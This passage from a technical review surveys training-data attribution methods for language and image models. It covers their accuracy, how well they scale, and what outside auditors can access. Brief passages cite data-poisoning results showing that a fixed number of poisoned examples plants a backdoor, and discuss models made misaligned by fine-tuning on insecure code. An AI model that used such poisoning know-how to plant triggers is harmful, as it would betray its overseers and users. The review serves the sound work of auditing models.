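The researchers tested this on two simulated robots over two rounds of training. They removed each of 100 random subsets of the data in turn, retrained 32 times without it, and let the robots generate new data in the second round. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) was about 0.19 for one robot and 0.22 for the other, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn. Following the effect into the next round therefore improved the predictions, but they were still weak. Including the second term, which accounts for the new data, made no measurable difference.

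The language model experiment used the same toxicity task as Hu and colleagues. The researchers scored answers over windows of up to two rounds and dropped the worst 10% of those with negative scores. This made training more than three times as fast as normal and more than twice as fast as with Hu and colleagues' method. In that comparison, both methods dropped only 10% of the negatively scored answers, although Hu and colleagues had originally dropped all of them.

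Neither study tested a prediction by removing chosen answers from a language model's training run and letting the model generate all its later answers afresh. The language model experiments showed that filtering made training faster and the text less toxic, but did not test how well the scores work as predictions.

### Rewards from an automatic check

For maths and code, a program can often check the answer, so developers can give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The dataset then contains prompts and a way to check the answers, but no answers for the model to copy, so the prompt is the natural unit for an audit.

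A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no reward signal. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a version of training that filters out such prompts.

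A prompt can therefore have no effect while it is too hard, a large effect when the model starts to solve it, and none again once the model always succeeds. An influence score computed from the finished model could miss that large effect entirely, as it could with a comparison the model has already learned in DPO.

*Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (2025) uses influence functions to choose data for training on checkable rewards, and calls this use an open question. Explaining a finished model is even harder, because each retraining run without a prompt would have to generate new answers throughout, and their randomness could easily hide the effect of a single prompt. Leave-one-out tests of attribution are still missing for language models trained on checkable rewards.

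## Where do the methods fail as models and datasets grow?

Large language models, like models trained on checkable rewards, seem to lack leave-one-out tests, which measure the effect of removing a single training example. Researchers have computed influence scores for models with 70 billion parameters, but they appear to have compared such scores with leave-one-out results only for language models with up to about one billion.

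### Computed scale and confirmed scale

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues scored pretraining documents for a model with 52 billion parameters. Li, Le and colleagues have since used LoRIF to score 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, an open model. As with OLMo-3-7B, they checked the scores by measuring how much one extra training step on the top-ranked examples raised the probability of the query. This tests the effect of adding examples, not of removing them. They also had a judge model rate how relevant the top-ranked example was to each of 1,000 queries. LoRIF's examples averaged 2.9 out of 5 and LoGRA's averaged 2.2, though a relevant example isn't necessarily influential.

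Researchers have run retraining tests on larger models when removing large groups of examples. *DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 maths problems and retrained it without the 500 to 3,000 that ranked highest. It did the same with Llama-3.1-8B and 20,000 instructions, but removed at least 5,000 at a time because its method and LoGRA gave similar results for smaller removals.

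| Study | Parameters | Data scored | How the researchers checked the scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 70 billion | 3.8 million fine-tuning examples | One more training step on the top examples |
| Grosse and colleagues | 52 billion | Part of the pretraining data | No check at this size; comparison with the PBRF on much smaller models |
| Pan and colleagues | 8 billion | 20,000 instructions | Retraining without the top 5,000 or more |
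| Pan and colleagues | 7 billion | 20,000 maths problems | Retraining without the top 500 to 3,000 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | 2 billion | Three instruction datasets | Retraining without a random 1% |
| Deng and colleagues | 1 billion | Alpaca | Removing single examples from single steps and replaying the run |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 0.124 billion | 1,024 Wikipedia passages | Retraining without single passages |

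Removing a large group is also an easier test to pass. If the test removes a quarter of the data, a method only has to rank more of the useful examples in its top quarter than its rival does, and their order within that quarter doesn't matter. Anyone who relies on the score of a single example in a 70-billion-parameter model is therefore extrapolating from models dozens of times smaller.

### Larger models need heavier compression

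Model size causes one problem directly, because a gradient contains one number for every parameter. LoGRA shortens both sides of a layer's gradient by a factor $f$, which leaves one number for every $f^2$ in the original. Li, Le and colleagues had to raise $f$ steeply to keep the storage manageable for larger models and datasets:

| Model | $f$ | Gradient entries per stored number | LoGRA's storage |
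| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 64 | 575 GiB |
| OLMo-3-7B | 128 | 16,384 | 1,639 GiB |
| Apertus-70B | 512 | 262,144 | 1,815 GiB |

Lighter compression gave better results on both of the larger models. Lowering LoRIF's $f$ from 128 to 16 on OLMo-3-7B raised its score in the extra-step test from 0.50% to 0.99%. On Apertus-70B, lowering $f$ from 256 to 64 raised the score from 0.26% to 0.39%, but increased the storage from 334 to 1,335 GiB. Some of the quality lost at scale therefore comes from limited storage, and a developer with more disks could avoid that loss. MAGIC needs no such compression, but it failed on long training runs.

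### One example in a growing dataset

Even a perfect method has less influence to find when a dataset is large. The most direct evidence comes from image generation. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) measured how much a generated image could change if any one unit of the training data were missing. A unit was a single image, all the pictures of one person or all the works of one artist. They kept the prompt and the random noise the same, so only the training data differed.

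Retraining for every omission would have taken too much compute, so the researchers built a model that they could take apart. It averages the predictions of several image generators trained separately, and each unit of training data has its own code that determines which generators train on it. With four generators, a unit with the code 1100 goes to the first two. Deleting those two leaves a model that was not trained on the unit. Every other unit has a different code with two ones, so at least one of the remaining generators was trained on it. Twenty generators allow 184,756 codes with ten ones, more than enough for the 162,770 images in the largest training set.

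Dai and Gifford trained 24 of these models on between 256 and 162,770 images. The largest change an omission could cause shrank as the training set grew, roughly following a power law. It shrank whether they omitted a single image, a person or an artist. It also shrank when they always omitted one ninety-sixth of the data, so the smaller share of a single unit in a larger dataset can't fully explain the effect. They suspect that large datasets contain every important feature many times over, so the rest of the data can replace whatever is missing.

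Generators trained on more data may also agree more closely with one another, in which case deleting some of them would matter less, regardless of which examples they were trained on. To rule this out, Dai and Gifford retrained ordinary models on handwritten digits, leaving out one image at a time. The 1,282 models showed the same decline, though only between training sets of 256 and 1,024 images.

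They conclude that attributing an output to a single unit is "practically impossible" for current image generators. That conclusion goes well beyond the sizes they tested, and they acknowledge that even models trained on a billion images occasionally reproduce one of them almost exactly. They expect redundancy to have a similar effect in other kinds of model, but they experimented only with images. In language models, Yu and colleagues found that attribution methods usually recovered a smaller share of the supporting documents when more documents stated the same fact. However, the effect of a group of examples may not shrink as the dataset grows. Souly and colleagues needed about as many poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a dataset of 100,000 as in one of 1,000, presumably because no other examples trained the model on what to do after the trigger.

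### Pooling noisy document scores

If scores for single documents are unreliable, averaging them may still show which kinds of text matter. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, did this for OLMo3-7B. They sorted its pretraining documents by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, and sampled up to 10,000 documents from each. With $s(j,q)$ as the influence of document $j$ on test question $q$, the score of a bin with documents $D_k$ is

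$$\bar s_k = \frac{1}{|D_k|\,|Q|}\sum_{j\in D_k}\sum_{q\in Q} s(j,q)$$

where $Q$ is the set of questions in a benchmark. If the errors in the document scores were independent, averaging 10,000 of them would make the error 100 times smaller. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the documents in a bin share, such as a bias towards short texts.

The pooled scores form a plausible pattern. Literature and writing about social life supported answers to questions about everyday social situations, while documentation and technical text supported answers about science and social science. Some details are harder to explain. For example, the bin that scored highest for social reasoning, 16 standard deviations above the average bin, held texts about literature in the format of customer support.

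To check the scores, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn the highest-scoring documents on each topic and compared the damage with that from unlearning random documents on the same topic. Unlearning the high-scoring documents did clearly more damage to social reasoning. The difference was weak for science and technology knowledge and not significant for social science knowledge. For science reasoning, unlearning the high-scoring documents typically did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Unlearning is also only a substitute for retraining, because it adjusts a model that the documents have already shaped. The project took about 37,000 GPU-hours.

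According to a later summary from MATS, a research training programme that supported the work, the unlearning results also held for two other open models with 7 billion parameters. However, which text supported which ability varied with the model and its training data. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that because a ranking is useful only for the run it describes, researchers should use rankings to find general properties of helpful text and then test those properties on new data.

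### Relevant only on average

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples with high influence scores contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without any sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For test sentences that only the model trained on the full data got right, they checked whether the removed sentences had high influence scores.

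On average, the methods found training sentences with the relevant construction, but their success rate varied widely between grammatical patterns. With the best method for each pattern, 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences for "There are few cars" contained the relevant construction, compared with 30% for reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself". Keyword search found the right sentences for reflexives every time. The methods produced these rankings by comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect version of it. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked much less well for reflexives and for words such as "anymore".

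Many of the other high-ranking sentences were still relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could help a model learn to match "himself" to "boy". For reflexives, the share of high-ranking sentences with the exact construction was higher in models trained on less text, so larger training sets seem to shift influence towards indirect evidence. That share changed little for the other three grammatical patterns.

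Facts were harder to trace. For the model trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the sentences ranked in the top ten named both parts of the fact, while 66% named just one. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." ranked highly because the researchers scaled every gradient to the same length, which favours very short texts that contain a name.

The filtering experiment suggests a reason. The Wikipedia model had learned about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both parts of a fact, along with many that named only one, and retrained the model. It failed on 261 of the learned facts but still got about 400 right. It may have guessed some of the 400 from other clues, since each question offered a fixed list of answers. For most of the 660 facts, then, no single sentence stating the fact was necessary for a correct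 answer.

Their models were small, but they cite similar results from models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact appeared in the top 500 only 30% to 55% of the time.

### What pretraining contributed

Influence scores for a fine-tuning set don't cover earlier training, so they can correctly identify the example that brought out a behaviour without showing where the behaviour came from. For example, the single refusal that Zhang and colleagues used may have worked mainly by reviving earlier safety training. If so, an auditor who examined only that refusal would learn little about how the model became able to refuse.

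Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extend influence functions back to the pretraining data. They assume that fine-tuning minimises its own loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters:

$$\theta^{\text{ft}} = \arg\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ft}}(\theta) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\rVert^2$$

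Setting the gradient to zero and differentiating gives the shift in the fine-tuned parameters that follows from a small shift in the pretrained ones:

$$(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)\,d\theta^{\text{ft}} = \alpha\, d\theta^{\text{pt}}$$

Removing a document $z$ from $N$ pretraining documents shifts the pretrained parameters by about $\frac{1}{N}H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{\text{pt}})$, as in an ordinary influence function. Its score is therefore

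$$\tau(z) = \frac{\alpha}{N}\,\nabla\phi(\theta^{\text{ft}})^\top (H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1} H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

When $\phi$ is a loss, a positive score means the document supports the answer. Bao and colleagues leave out the constant $\alpha/N$, which doesn't affect the ranking. With $\alpha = 0.0001$, fine-tuning preserves only 0.1% of the shift in a direction where the fine-tuning loss has a curvature of 0.1, but all of it in a completely flat direction. A document's effect therefore survives mainly in directions that the new data don't constrain.

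Real fine-tuning usually has no such penalty. Bao and colleagues justify the penalty by showing that in two pairs of models, the distance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights was at most 8% of the length of the pretrained weights. They then traced facts in a fine-tuned model with 560 million parameters. With light damping, their method ranked supporting sentences higher than a single-stage influence function did, although its results were far from perfect. With heavy damping, both did about as well as a gradient dot product. They did not retrain the model without the supporting sentences.

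They also tried the method on dolly-v2-3b, which answered that fortune cookies originated in China. The highest-scoring Wikipedia article was about fortune cookies, but it traced similar cookies to Kyoto, Japan. The article's relevance is weak evidence for the method, because a similarity search had already narrowed the candidates to articles on related subjects.

As a simpler shortcut, Matlin and colleagues took the document gradients from the pretrained model and the query gradients from its instruction-tuned version, and ignored the curvature of the fine-tuning stage.

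### Can a small model stand in for a large one?

Scoring the data with a small model would save most of the computation. Reddy and colleagues chose the data for SafeTulu this way with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. The main evidence that small models can be informative comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* by Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), who trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets and compared their losses on six tests. When a change of dataset raised or lowered the loss of a 760-million-parameter model, it usually did the same to a 57-million-parameter model trained with 175 times less compute. For an even smaller model, the agreement was weaker on two of the six tests, both question-answering tasks.

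This is useful for choosing between whole datasets, but it doesn't show that small and large models agree about individual examples. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution itself only on image classifiers. Attribution scores from classifiers 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest classifier's outputs almost as well as its own scores did (linear datamodeling scores of 0.19 and 0.21), but neither set was very accurate.

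*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* found that when one model stands in for another, its architecture matters more than its size. Stand-ins of different sizes worked well if they had the same general architecture as the target model. Stand-ins with randomly chosen architectures failed, even when the researchers trained them to imitate the target's outputs. Even untrained models gave informative scores, which suggests that the scores partly measure how similar two examples are under a given architecture. This information should transfer easily between models, but it can't explain why one model learned a behaviour and another did not.

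Evidence from language models is mixed on whether one model's results apply to another. Luo and colleagues used a ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose which responses to rewrite for three other models, including larger ones and ones from other families. This changed the models' behaviour, sometimes less and sometimes more than using each model's own ranking. If another model's ranking can do better, a model's own ranking can't be very precise. Gradients can also differ sharply between models. When Reddy and colleagues traced Mistral's harmful answers through the gradients of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, secure code usually scored higher than the insecure code that had made both models misaligned.

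A small model may also never develop the behaviour being traced. In Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiment, only two very large open models became misaligned with both random seeds. If a small model used in place of a large one doesn't become misaligned, it produces no bad answers to trace, and retraining it without some of the examples would not show which ones cause the misalignment.

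### What outside auditors can see

Developers can in principle use any of these methods on their own models. Outside auditors often lack the material that the methods need:

| Method | What it needs besides the training data |
| --- | --- |
| Keyword search, safety classifier | Nothing from the developer |
| Representation similarity, influence functions | The final parameters |
| TracIn, LESS, SOURCE | Parameters from several checkpoints |
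| MAGIC | The data order, settings and optimiser states, or the means to repeat the run |
| DAUNCE | The ability to fine-tune many copies and measure their losses |

The training data is the hardest item to replace. Matlin and colleagues point out that a model with public weights but undisclosed pretraining data is unsuitable for gradient-based attribution of documents. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but an auditor can't compute scores for single examples from a summary. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* considers auditors who can't access the trained model, but it still assumes that they have the complete training set.

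DAUNCE can work without a model's parameters or gradients. In the version for closed models, the auditor fine-tunes many copies of a model, each on a different random subset of the data, and records each copy's loss on every training example and query. A training example gets a high score for a query if their losses tend to rise and fall together across the copies. Pan and colleagues show that with suitable random perturbations, the expected covariance of the two losses approximately equals the usual influence function. In their experiments they used the correlation instead, because it worked better.

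The number of copies limits how well this can identify a single example. With 100 copies, the losses on two unrelated examples will typically correlate by about 0.1 in either direction by chance. Among 20,000 unrelated examples, the highest correlation would be about 0.4. Chance errors matter much less when the auditor removes thousands of examples together, as Pan and colleagues did with Qwen and Llama. On the maths problems, removing the examples that DAUNCE ranked highest lowered accuracy more than removing LoGRA's did. On the instructions, DAUNCE did slightly worse than LoGRA when they removed 5,000 examples and clearly better when they removed more.

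Pan and colleagues also applied DAUNCE to several of OpenAI's GPT models and describe this as the first data attribution on proprietary language models. Their evidence consists of case studies rather than measurements of how the models change when examples are removed from the training data. The method scores only examples that the auditor supplies, so it can trace the effects of a customer's fine-tuning data but can't reveal which of OpenAI's own training examples shaped the model.
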